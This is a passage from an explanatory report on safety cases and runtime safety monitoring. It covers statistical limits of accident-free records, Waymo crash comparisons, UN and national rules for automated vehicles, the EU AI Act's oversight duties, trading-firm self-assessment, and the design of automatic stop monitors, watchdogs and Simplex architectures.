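Schnelle and colleagues intend the scores mainly to help a company decide what to improve, and they describe the method as "not conclusive on its own". The average could be high even if 99 claims had excellent support and the hundredth, that the brakes work, had none.

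### How much does a clean record prove?

One can also judge a system by its operating record instead of the argument in its safety case, but simple probability shows that years without an accident are only limited evidence of safety. The Nimrod's defenders relied on such a record to conclude that the aircraft was safe.

Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of trials, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

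(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A hundred successful trials are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. The same formula works for years or miles if the risk stays constant. Even if one counts the Nimrod's 30 years as free of such fires, the upper limit for the fleet is 3/30, or one fire every ten years. But the risk changed when BAE's predecessor fitted the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so by 2004 the relevant record was only about 15 years long. That raises the limit to one fire every five years, before allowing for the ageing of the aircraft.

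Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Setting 3/*n* equal to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives *n* as about 275 million miles, the distance the cars must drive without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it. If one death occurs, the upper limit becomes about 4.7/*n* and the fleet needs about 435 million miles.

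The required test distance also depends on how safely people drive. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. The required distance is 273 million miles at the lower rate and 214 million at the higher one, so the test becomes easier for autonomous vehicles when the human death rate rises.

In 2016 these distances seemed out of reach. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). If none of those 200 million miles had involved a death, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, still slightly above the range for human drivers. The second 100 million miles took about seven months.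 At that pace, Waymo would have reached 275 million in about July 2026.

The calculation behind that distance treats every mile as a trial of the same system, but a fleet's software changes along the way, and each new version starts with no miles driven. Even a perfect record over that distance would only support the claim that the cars are no deadlier than average drivers on the roads where the fleet operates.

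### What the crash comparisons show

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so comparing a fleet with human drivers on injuries takes fewer miles. At the 2018 rate of 78 injuries per 100 million miles, a fleet would need about 3.8 million injury-free miles to show by the same test that it matches human drivers. In practice fleets do have injury crashes, so researchers compare their rates directly with those of human drivers.

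Waymo's own researchers have produced much of this work. In 2024, Kusano and colleagues compared 7.1 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and found that the driverless cars had an 80 per cent lower rate of crashes with any reported injury and a 55 per cent lower rate of police-reported crashes. They corrected for vehicle type, road type and the many unreported human crashes. A later comparison over 56.7 million miles divided the crashes into eleven types, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

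Insurance claims provide a partial check, since Waymo doesn't decide who files them. Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re examined claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Property damage claims were 88 per cent lower than for the general driving population, and bodily injury claims were 92 per cent lower. Even against newer human-driven cars with driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

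The claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers in these cities has good support, because the differences are large and go in the same direction in two kinds of record. A study by an outside group with full access to the data would strengthen the claim, since Waymo took part in both lines of work. The studies provide little evidence about deaths, which are still too rare to compare, or about cities with snow, and none about other companies. Similar studies of those companies would need mileage figures, which many operators don't publish.

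*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types among driverless vehicles with the mix among human drivers, which requires no mileage data. However, this comparison cannot show how often either group crashes. Suppose intersection crashes make up 20 per cent of human drivers' crashes but 8 per cent of driverless vehicles' crashes. The driverless vehicles could be crashing half as often overall and 80 per cent less often at intersections, or they could be having intersection crashes as often as human drivers and other kinds of crashes far more often.

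Estimates for the whole industry are rougher still. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) calculates that incidents fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. Nobody had counted all the miles for 2025, so the paper estimates them from Waymo's mileage and its share of the industry. One source puts that share at 49 per cent and another at 68, and the paper uses the average. The 2025 figure would be roughly 4.3 with the lower share and 7.4 with the higher. Incidents per mile probably fell, but by an uncertain amount.

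A reader should also check that both sides of a comparison count the same thing. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, close to the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes. The paper cautions that its incidents include near misses and software anomalies, which no human driver would report to the police. The incidents also come from several jurisdictions, while the miles come only from California. Both mismatches make the autonomous vehicles look worse, but an incident database can also miss minor crashes, which makes them look better. With biases in both directions, the similarity between the two rates is close to meaningless.

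### Noticing when a claim becomes false

Engineers attach measurements called safety performance indicators to individual claims in a safety case. Each indicator has a limit, and a reading beyond it means that the claim is false or no longer has enough support. Fleet-wide crash rates, by contrast, don't show which claim failed, and they reveal a problem only after people have been hurt.

In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on the Nimrod XV227, almost two years before another Nimrod, XV230, caught fire. Haddon-Cave wrote in his review that the rupture should have been a "wake up call". If the safety case had claimed that these ducts stay intact, and an indicator had counted ruptures against a limit of zero, this one rupture would have forced the engineers to reopen hazard H73.

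Some indicators give warning before a claim fails. One claim in the shuttle's safety case is that the brakes grip within 0.5 seconds of the signal, and the shuttle can record the delay at every stop. If the average rises from 0.3 to 0.45 seconds over a summer, the claim is still true, but a mechanic should look at the brakes.

Predictions about rare events take longer to check. The shuttle's fault tree predicted that both sensors would miss a pedestrian once in 500,000 encounters. Suppose the operator counts four such misses in the first 500,000 encounters. If the prediction were right, four or more would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so the engineers should suspect that the two sensors' misses share a cause. At 2,000 encounters a day, collecting that much data takes about eight months. Misses by the camera alone should occur about twice a day, so a camera fault would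 show up within weeks.

The operator also has to make sure that the indicator can register the event. If both of a shuttle's sensors miss a pedestrian, the shuttle logs nothing, and the count stays at zero however often this happens. Someone has to find these misses another way, for example by comparing a sample of video from a separate roadside camera with what the shuttle detected.

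## Who must produce a safety case, and what must it show?

British law forbids running a nuclear plant or an oil platform without a safety case, and from early 2027 vehicle makers will need one to get an automated vehicle approved under a new UN regulation. European, British and American law does not require trading firms to produce one, though it does require them to review their controls every year. The operator of a driverless shuttle might also write a safety case voluntarily, to find out what could go wrong.

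| | Safety case required? | What the company must produce | Who examines it before operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear site, UK | Yes | Safety cases from design to decommissioning | The company, and the nuclear regulator where it chooses |
| Offshore installation, UK | Yes | A safety case covering major accidents | The offshore regulator, which must accept it |
| Automated vehicle, UN Regulation No. 185 | Yes | A safety case and a safety management system | A government approval authority |
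| Automated vehicle, US federal law | No | The maker's own certification to ordinary vehicle standards | Nobody outside the company |
| High-risk AI in infrastructure, EU | No | Risk management and technical documentation | Usually the company that supplies the AI |
| Algorithmic trading firm, EU and UK | No | An annual validation report | The firm's own staff |
| Broker with market access, US | No | An annual review and a certificate from the chief executive | The broker's own staff |

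### Nuclear sites and offshore platforms in Britain

A company needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation to run a British nuclear site. The licence has 36 standard conditions. Condition 14 requires the company to have arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases at every stage of the plant's life. Condition 23 requires a safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and the safety case must identify the limits within which the plant must stay. For example, if the safety argument holds only while a coolant stays below 300°C, operators must keep it below that temperature.

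Condition 27, which covers stop functions, prohibits operating the plant unless its safety mechanisms, devices and circuits are suitable, properly connected and in good working order. Condition 28 requires regular inspection and testing. A nuclear operator that runs a reactor with a disconnected shutdown sensor therefore breaches its licence even if nothing goes wrong.

The current offshore regulations, which date from 2015, keep Lord Cullen's main requirements, including that the regulator must accept the safety case before a new installation starts work. The operator must also show that it has arrangements for auditing its management system. Independent specialists verify the equipment that safety depends on, such as emergency shutdown valves. The operator must review the whole safety case at least every five years and get the regulator's acceptance again before making a major change.

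Offshore operators also have a legal duty to follow the procedures described in their safety case. This rules out what happened with the Nimrod, where very few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had heard of its safety case. The operator remains responsible even after the regulator accepts the safety case, so it can't defend itself after an accident by citing that acceptance.

### Two UN texts for automated vehicles

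On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted two texts on automated driving. Their technical requirements are essentially the same, but they belong to different treaties and have different legal effects.

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, the UK and Japan. Most of these countries approve a type of vehicle before it can be sold, and they recognise each other's approvals. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties voted on the regulation, all in favour. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. It is not binding by itself. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, explains that each country is expected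 to start its own process for adopting all or part of such a text. A country that decides it can't must give its reasons in writing.

Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives an expected date about a month after the vote. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) is more reliable and gives a much later date for Regulation No. 185. The UN notified the parties on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. The regulation enters into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. For GTR No. 26, the vote was the final international step, and when the rules take effect now depends on each country's own law.

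Both texts cover systems that perform the entire driving task within their operating domain. They include systems that let a driver look away from the road on a motorway but require the driver to take over when asked. The UN texts call this person the fallback user. Systems that only assist a driver, such as adaptive cruise control, stay under other rules.

### What the manufacturer has to show

Traditional vehicle rules set a test and a pass mark. Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026 that the new rules rely more on the company's management, its safety case and its reports from the road, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The January draft requires, for example, that the system's driving not cause a collision, but it sets no numerical performance limits and prescribes no particular technology, according to the law firm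 Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

The **safety management system** consists of the policies, responsibilities and procedures a manufacturer uses to control risk, from development through use on the road. Internal and external auditors must examine it periodically.

An audit of this kind can easily become a check on paperwork. A draft of the official guidance expected companies to develop their staff's competence through structured training and to have effective communication channels. One proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would check only whether the company maintains training plans and whether the channels exist, so a company could pass even if nobody had followed its training plan.

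In the safety case, the manufacturer must support the claim that the system is free from unreasonable risk, using the usual structure of claims, arguments and evidence. It must describe the operating domain, including geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. It must also identify the hazards and explain how it has reduced them.

The manufacturer covers the stop function when explaining what happens after a fault. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a late amendment to the GTR that calls for a description of how each automated driving feature responds to failures. The response could be a fallback, duplicate components, components of different designs or the removal of some automated functions. If a shuttle loses its laser scanner, for example, the manufacturer might argue that the cameras alone can guide it to the kerb, and the safety case would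 then need evidence for that claim.

**Three kinds of testing.** Manufacturers must test in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, because each can reveal problems that the others miss. A simulator can run the same junction thousands of times with small changes, but the results depend on how accurately it models the sensors and other drivers. The same late amendment therefore requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. On a track, engineers can stage a dangerous event with a dummy pedestrian, while public roads expose the vehicle to events that nobody thought to stage.

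The authority can also run its own confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises draft guidance that lets the assessor base test scenarios on the claims in the safety case and set them inside, at the edge of, or outside the operating domain. Tests outside the domain are useful for checking stop functions, since a vehicle approved for dry roads must respond sensibly when it starts to snow. Confirmatory tests may also be simulated, but an assessor who uses the manufacturer's own simulator probably learns little about that simulator's errors.

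The guidance is weaker on how many tests are enough. For tests of the fallback response, one proposal encourages manufacturers to justify which scenarios they chose and how many, but it removed the references to statistical methods. Those methods matter because, by the arithmetic in the previous section, thirty successes in thirty independent trials still leave room for a failure rate of about 10 per cent. Even if a manufacturer justified its choice of those thirty scenarios well, the regulator would not know whether the fallback fails one time in ten or one time in a thousand.

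After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to correct its list of hazards. The vehicles must also record safety-related data in a form that investigators can retrieve. These duties give legal backing to the safety performance indicators that Wagner and Carlan recommend, though the manufacturer still does most of the measuring.

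One reportable occurrence is a failure to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN texts' name for the stable state that ends a fallback. In April 2026 the engineering society SAE argued that the text does not require a report when the vehicle reaches this condition in an unsafe place or conflicts with other traffic on the way there. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE's reason is that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place.

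On that reading, the ten or so robotaxis that halted in traffic lanes in San Francisco's North Beach district would not have counted as failures under this heading, because they did stop. They might still have breached a separate requirement not to disrupt traffic unreasonably, but the regulator would have had to learn about them another way, and the manufacturer's statistics on successful fallbacks would overstate how well the fallbacks had worked on the street.

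SAE also proposed that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that conclusion. This would spare regulators thousands of trivial reports. It would also let a company delay reporting a rare but lethal fault, because companies know least about how often rare faults occur. A lower threshold for severe faults would fix this without adding many reports.

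### How good is a competent and careful driver?

Freedom from unreasonable risk is hard to measure, so the texts also require the system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

The careful driver in the UN's test is better than the average driver, because crash statistics include people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles, and the worst drivers account for 5 per cent of the miles and 30 per cent of the crashes (invented figures). The other drivers then have 1.4 crashes in every 950,000 miles, or about 1.5 per million. An automated vehicle with 1.8 crashes per million miles would be safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful one. Published comparisons of Waymo with human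 drivers mostly use the general driving population, so they do not directly show whether its vehicles are safer than a careful driver, although reductions of 80 or 90 per cent leave a large margin.

The regulation doesn't specify how to define this driver. A guidance proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls the driver a general concept and a "technology-neutral comparator". Manufacturers have to explain how they define and apply it, taking account of national differences. They can model a reference driver and compare its reactions with the vehicle's, or they can define good behaviour for each situation. The proposal allows either approach or a combination, and doesn't presume that one is better.

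Some flexibility is unavoidable, because nobody has a data set consisting only of careful drivers. But it allows two manufacturers to use different reference drivers. If one assumes that a careful driver brakes 0.8 seconds after a child steps into the road and another assumes 1.2 seconds, the second has given its vehicle an easier test. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 5.6 metres in the extra 0.4 seconds. An assessor who accepts both safety cases has approved two standards of safety, so the choice of reference driver deserves at least as much scrutiny as the test results.

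### Who reviews the safety case

Under Regulation No. 185, a national approval authority reviews the safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that under the GTR, the reviewer can be a designated assessor, depending on the country. Mutual recognition makes the approval authority's review more important, because one country's approval opens the markets of the others.

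Switzerland asked in January 2026 whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to countries that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere. The UK's representative replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. A manufacturer could therefore seek approval from the authority that scrutinises applications least. Nobody has evidence that manufacturers will do this, since the regulation is not yet in force.

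The regulation's instructions for assessors are also incomplete. In a paper dated 30 September 2026 (listed by GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), the UK compared the regulation's requirements with the assessment section. It found that some requirements have no specific assessment provision and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. Until these gaps are fixed, two competent authorities could check different things when examining the same safety case.

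Another open question is who should write the safety case when the vehicle and its driving system come from different companies. The UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency have considered letting a supplier get separate approval for the driving system, so that assessors would not have to repeat the same work for every model of car that uses it. But the supplier might withhold information from the car maker, and it could be unclear who is legally responsible for which requirement. The shuttle's stopping distance shows the difficulty, because the driving system signals the stop but the distance depends on the vehicle's brakes, tyres and weight.

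Regulators expect to amend the texts at least twice, with final drafts due by January 2029, and have prepared a guidance document for the World Forum's November 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA called the texts the beginning of an evolving framework, not a "definitive validation of this technology". That description is fair, because the guidance still leaves a lot open.

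### What individual countries require

The EU already had its own approval rule for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, which requires a safety management system and documentation demonstrating that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks. According to Inside Global Tech, the EU is likely to bring the UN regulation into its approval system soon after adoption, which would make European manufacturers' existing duty more detailed.

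Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar benchmark by requiring the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The Act leaves most of the detail about evidence to later regulations. The government has been aiming to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

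China has moved faster from the international text to a binding national standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it published the mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 on 30 July 2026, which applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative had told the UN working party in January that the national rules would build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions.

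US federal law does not require vehicle manufacturers to produce a safety case. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which by law must be specific and objective. A safety case fits badly into that system because judging whether an argument is convincing is not an objective test like measuring a braking distance. Sidley considered it almost certain that the United States would not copy the UN text into its regulations.

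NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it published a list of proposed topics, including a chapter on safety cases, and it is taking comments until 31 July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework.

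American regulators currently learn about problems mainly from what happens on the road. NHTSA has asked to renew its incident reporting requirements for three years in a streamlined form. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) represents the state agencies that license drivers and vehicles. In its comments on the draft GTR, it asked for access to safety data beyond the safety case, and for a central repository where manufacturers would record software updates and the reasons for them. These records would help with the problem, raised in the previous section, that a fleet's mileage is hard to interpret without knowing when its software changed.

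Federal law does not require a safety case for driverless cars, but states can add their own requirements. California's Department of Motor Vehicles already requires permits for testing and deploying these cars, and in 2025 it began a rule change that would require applicants to submit a safety case.

### AI in European infrastructure

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management or operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A system that monitors water pressure to protect the pipes would qualify, but one that forecasts electricity demand to help a utility set prices probably would not.

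The supplier, which the Act calls the provider, has to run a risk management process, test the system, write technical documentation and monitor the system after sale. Much of this material would belong in a safety case. But the Act doesn't require an argument connecting it, so a provider can hand over a risk register and test results without explaining why the results are enough to show the system is safe. For infrastructure, the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body.

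Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limitations, override its output and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". This duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the Act sets no time limit for the halt and no interval for testing the button.

Article 14 also does not define the safe state, which the provider may be unable to work out alone. For example, when software that controls the pumps filling a reservoir is stopped, the reservoir could overflow if the pumps stay at their last setting, or a town could run out of water by evening if they switch off. The provider knows what its software does when someone presses the stop button, but the water company knows how long the reservoir's water will last. The Act requires the water company, as the deployer,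 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For the stop to work, the two companies also have to agree on what it should do to the pumps.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, Article 14 does not require an AI system in a European water network to have a stop button, though its owner may choose to include one or another law may require one.

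### Trading firms examine themselves

Trading firms in the EU must follow technical rules for algorithmic trading known as RTS 6, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. Article 9 comes closest to requiring a safety case. Once a year, the firm must review and validate its trading systems, algorithms and strategies, its governance and approval procedures, its business continuity plans, and its overall compliance with the law on algorithmic trading.

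The firm's risk management function writes up the results in a validation report, with help from staff who have the technical knowledge. The firm's internal audit function, if it has one, checks the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies described in the report. The annual exercise includes a stress test at twice the highest message volume of the past six months. If a firm's systems handled at most 3 million messages in a day during that period, the firm would have to show that they can handle 6 million.

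The review that Article 9 requires shares some of the strengths of a safety case. It covers the organisation as well as the software, involves people who did not write the algorithms, and is repeated every year. But it checks the firm against a list of requirements and does not call for an argument that the system is safe. For example, the first section discussed the claim that no order leaves the firm after the loss limit is reached. A validation report can record that the firm has a loss limit and tested it. A safety case would also have to explain why the test covers every route an order can take out of the firm, including through an old server left running by mistake.

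In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers that have access to an exchange or give it to their customers. It requires them to run automatic checks on orders, and to review the effectiveness of their controls at least once a year and document the review. The chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. The broker keeps the certificate in its own records, where the regulator can inspect it.

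Having to sign the certificate personally gives the chief executive a good reason to ask questions first. But a reader would learn much less from the certificate than from a safety case, because it states only the top-level claim, without the supporting argument and evidence. The evidence from a careful review would be in the broker's files, so a reader can't tell from the certificate whether the review was careful.

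The arguments for this lighter treatment are stronger against requiring a regulator's approval than against requiring a safety case. A trading firm's losses fall first on its owners, who have a strong interest in avoiding them, while the people on an oil platform or in front of a robotaxi may have no say in how anyone runs it. Trading algorithms also change so often that approving each one in advance would be slow and expensive. But a firm could keep one safety case for its order limits and stop functions, which change less often than its strategies, and update it during the annual review.

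Self-assessment also works only if firms do it properly. In August 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's market regulator, published a review of algorithmic trading controls at ten firms that trade with their own money. It looked at how they applied RTS 6, including their governance, testing and surveillance for market abuse. The FCA found good practice, but also self-assessments that lacked detail, incomplete testing records, and compliance staff without enough technical knowledge to challenge the people who build the algorithms.

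Because the system depends on self-assessment, a thin self-assessment is a serious weakness, although ten firms are too few to show how common the problem is. Article 12 of RTS 6 requires firms to have kill functionality, the ability to cancel all their waiting orders at once. The FCA's published findings do not cover it, so they do not show whether the ten firms' kill switches would have worked.

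## How does an automatic monitor decide when to stop a system?

A kill switch works only if a person notices the trouble in time, which is often impossible. A driverless car travelling at 54 km/h reaches an obstacle 30 metres away in two seconds. An automatic monitor can react faster than a person, but its designers have to decide beforehand what it should watch, where to set the limit, how to confirm a reading and how to respond. They also have to decide how long the system stays stopped and what must be true before it restarts.

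### Choosing the quantity and the limit

A monitor has to measure something that warns of harm while there is still time to prevent it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer brake in time. A monitor that watches only for contact would therefore react too late, while one that combines distance and speed can act early enough.

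*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a monitor that checked only the car's current state, using simulated drives with a faulty route planner. Cars entered restricted zones at a rate of 0.31 with no monitor and 0.29 with this one, which is no real improvement, even though the monitor triggered about 30 fallbacks on average.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) separates the bounds that the system must never cross from an inner threshold at which the monitor acts. The gap between them must be large enough for the whole recovery to take place. For the car, the outer bound is contact with the obstacle, and a time budget determines the inner threshold.

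### The time budget

Detection, decision and action together must take less time than the hazard needs to develop. ASTM requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. Suppose the car needs 0.1 seconds to deliver an image, 0.2 to recognise and confirm an obstacle, 0.05 to decide and 0.15 for the brakes to grip. That is half a second, and if the brakes then slow the car at 4 m/s², the formula from the shuttle example gives a stopping distance of

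15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 4) = 7.5 + 28.1 = 35.6 metres

At its current speed, the car would reach a stationary obstacle at that distance in 2.4 seconds. If the monitor does not act until the obstacle is 32 metres away, the car hits it at about 19 km/h.

The threshold also needs a margin for what can happen between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to calculate this margin from the system's fastest possible rate of change and the time between checks. With ten checks a second, the car can come 1.5 metres closer before the next check, so the threshold rises to about 37 metres. If a faulty controller also accelerates at 2 m/s² during the half-second delay before the brakes grip, the stopping distance grows to about 40 metres, not counting the 1.5-metre margin.

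If the sensors reliably detect obstacles only up to 30 metres away, no threshold makes driving at 15 metres per second safe. Even without those margins, the car has to stay below about 13.6 metres per second, or the engineers have to shorten the delay.

### Confirming the reading

A monitor that acts on every alarm causes false trips. If a car's monitor makes ten checks a second for eight hours a day, it makes 288,000 checks daily, so even a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 causes about three false trips a day. If a real emergency occurs once every 100 days, the car stops needlessly about 288 times for each necessary stop.

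Requiring two alarms in a row prevents fewer false trips when errors last longer than one check, as they often do. If the errors are independent, the chance of two in succession is 1 in 10 billion, which means one false trip in about 95 years. But if low sun causes a false alarm and there is an even chance that the next check is wrong too, the car still makes between one and two false trips a day.

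In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) tested a monitor on Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulator. The monitor reads the messages between the software's parts 20 times a second and predicts whether the car will crash within three seconds. The researchers tried two alarm limits, set to wrongly flag about 5 per cent or about 1 per cent of safe moments in a separate set of runs, and required either one alarm or three in a row. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages and apply to the monitor before a later stage of extra training.

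| Situation | Target false-alarm rate per check | Alarms required in a row | Crash runs with an alarm | Safe runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars cutting in on a highway | 5% | 1 | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
| | 5% | 3 | 25 of 25 | 39 of 50 |
| | 1% | 1 | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 |
| | 1% | 3 | 16 of 25 | 19 of 50 |
| Intersection without a protected turn | 5% | 1 | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| | 5% | 3 | 91 of 99 | 18 of 33 |
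| | 1% | 1 | 64 of 99 | 4 of 33 |
| | 1% | 3 | 55 of 99 | 2 of 33 |

On the highway at the stricter setting, the monitor raised three false alarms in a row in 19 of the 50 safe runs. If its errors had been independent, this would have happened in fewer than one. The scene barely changes in the 50 milliseconds between checks, so whatever caused one false alarm usually caused another at the next check. Requiring three alarms in a row also increased the number of missed crashes from four to nine.

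The monitor still did better than simpler methods. At the intersection, it gave a median warning of 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for a rule based on time to collision (the distance divided by the closing speed). A car travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle covers 16.5 metres in 1.1 seconds, which is less than half its stopping distance. In 2.8 seconds it covers 42 metres, which is enough to stop, but half the monitor's warnings gave less time than that.

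None of the highway settings would be suitable for triggering an emergency stop. An even larger share of the alarms would be false on real roads, because very few real journeys end in a crash, whereas a third of the simulated highway runs did.

Voting confirms a reading with separate sensors instead of repeated checks. In two-out-of-three voting, the system stops when at least two of three sensors report danger. Suppose each sensor misses one danger in 100 and gives a false alarm in one check in 1,000, and that their errors are independent:

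| Rule for stopping | Missed dangers | False alarms per check |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two sensors | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Both of two sensors | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two out of three sensors | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 330,000 |

With two sensors, the designer has to choose between reducing false stops and reducing missed hazards. Requiring two out of three sensors to agree before stopping reduces both, and a single dead sensor can neither cause a stop nor prevent one. But low sun can blind three identical cameras at the same time, so a mixture of cameras, radar and laser scanners is better.

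### Acting, holding and restarting

A full stop is the most disruptive response, so designers often put milder ones before it. The car could warn a remote operator when one sensor degrades, slow down when two sensors disagree, refuse to enter junctions if the disagreement lasts, and stop when an obstacle crosses the threshold. Slowing from 15 to 8 metres per second reduces the stopping distance from 35.6 metres to 12, which leaves more time to confirm the reading. A false alarm then causes a few seconds of slow driving. A warning doesn't reduce the danger, so the time budget has to include the three seconds an operator might take to answer.

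After acting, the monitor needs a rule for when to give control back. Hobbs and colleagues call a stop "latched" if it stays in force until a separate release condition is met, and "unlatched" if it ends as soon as the reading returns to normal. An unlatched stop can switch on and off repeatedly. For example, a car brakes until its lower speed makes the distance acceptable, then the main controller accelerates and the car has to brake again. This repeated switching, which engineers call chattering, wears out equipment and throws passengers about.

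A minimum holding time prevents the fastest switching between controllers. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the main controller gets control back only after the backup has had time to stabilise the vehicle. Setting different limits for stopping and resuming also helps, for example stopping at 37 metres and resuming at 50 metres.

After a fault, the system should restart only once it has passed a self-test, because waiting does not repair a broken sensor. If the cause is unclear, a person should investigate and decide whether to restart it. Someone also has to check the surroundings before the car moves, because people may have walked up to it while it was stopped.

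### Watchdogs and heartbeats

All of this assumes that the software is still running. A frozen computer may keep sending its last command, with no alarm.

A watchdog timer detects a frozen program. Microchip's *Watchdog Timer* describes one with its own clock, which counts up while the main program runs. The program must reset the count to zero at regular intervals. If it freezes, the count reaches its maximum and the watchdog restarts the computer. The engineer can choose an interval from 8 milliseconds to 8 seconds. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 12 centimetres in the shortest interval and 120 metres in the longest.

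A broken program can still reset the timer, for instance if it is stuck in a short loop that contains the reset instruction. A windowed watchdog catches some of these faults because, as All About Circuits explains, it also restarts the computer when a reset comes too early. In a program with many tasks, one task can freeze while another keeps resetting the timer. EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers, describes a common solution in which every task has to check in before a dedicated task may reset the timer.

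A watchdog that restarts a car's computer should also apply the brakes or hand control to a backup, because a restart alone does not put a moving car in a safe state. At 54 km/h, the car travels 30 metres with nobody steering during a two-second restart.

A heartbeat is a regular message that shows one component that another is still running. If the remote operator's desk sends the car ten heartbeats a second, the car can start its fallback after three are missing. This is safer than relying on a stop command alone, because a broken connection blocks the command but also ends the heartbeat. Heartbeats can also cause false trips, since a short gap in mobile coverage looks the same to the car as a failed control desk. A heartbeat shows only that the sender is running, so a controller that is steering towards an obstacle can still send heartbeats on time.

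### Handing control to a simpler controller

Some systems, such as aircraft in flight, cannot just switch off. The Simplex architecture gives them a second controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. A more complex controller normally runs the system because it performs better, and a decision module switches to the simple one when necessary.

Sha, one of the originators of the idea, explains it in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) using two programs that sort a list. One is fast but unverified, and the other is slow but proven correct. The fast program may rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. A checker then confirms that the list is in order, which is much easier than sorting it. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the result is always correct however bad the fast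 program is.

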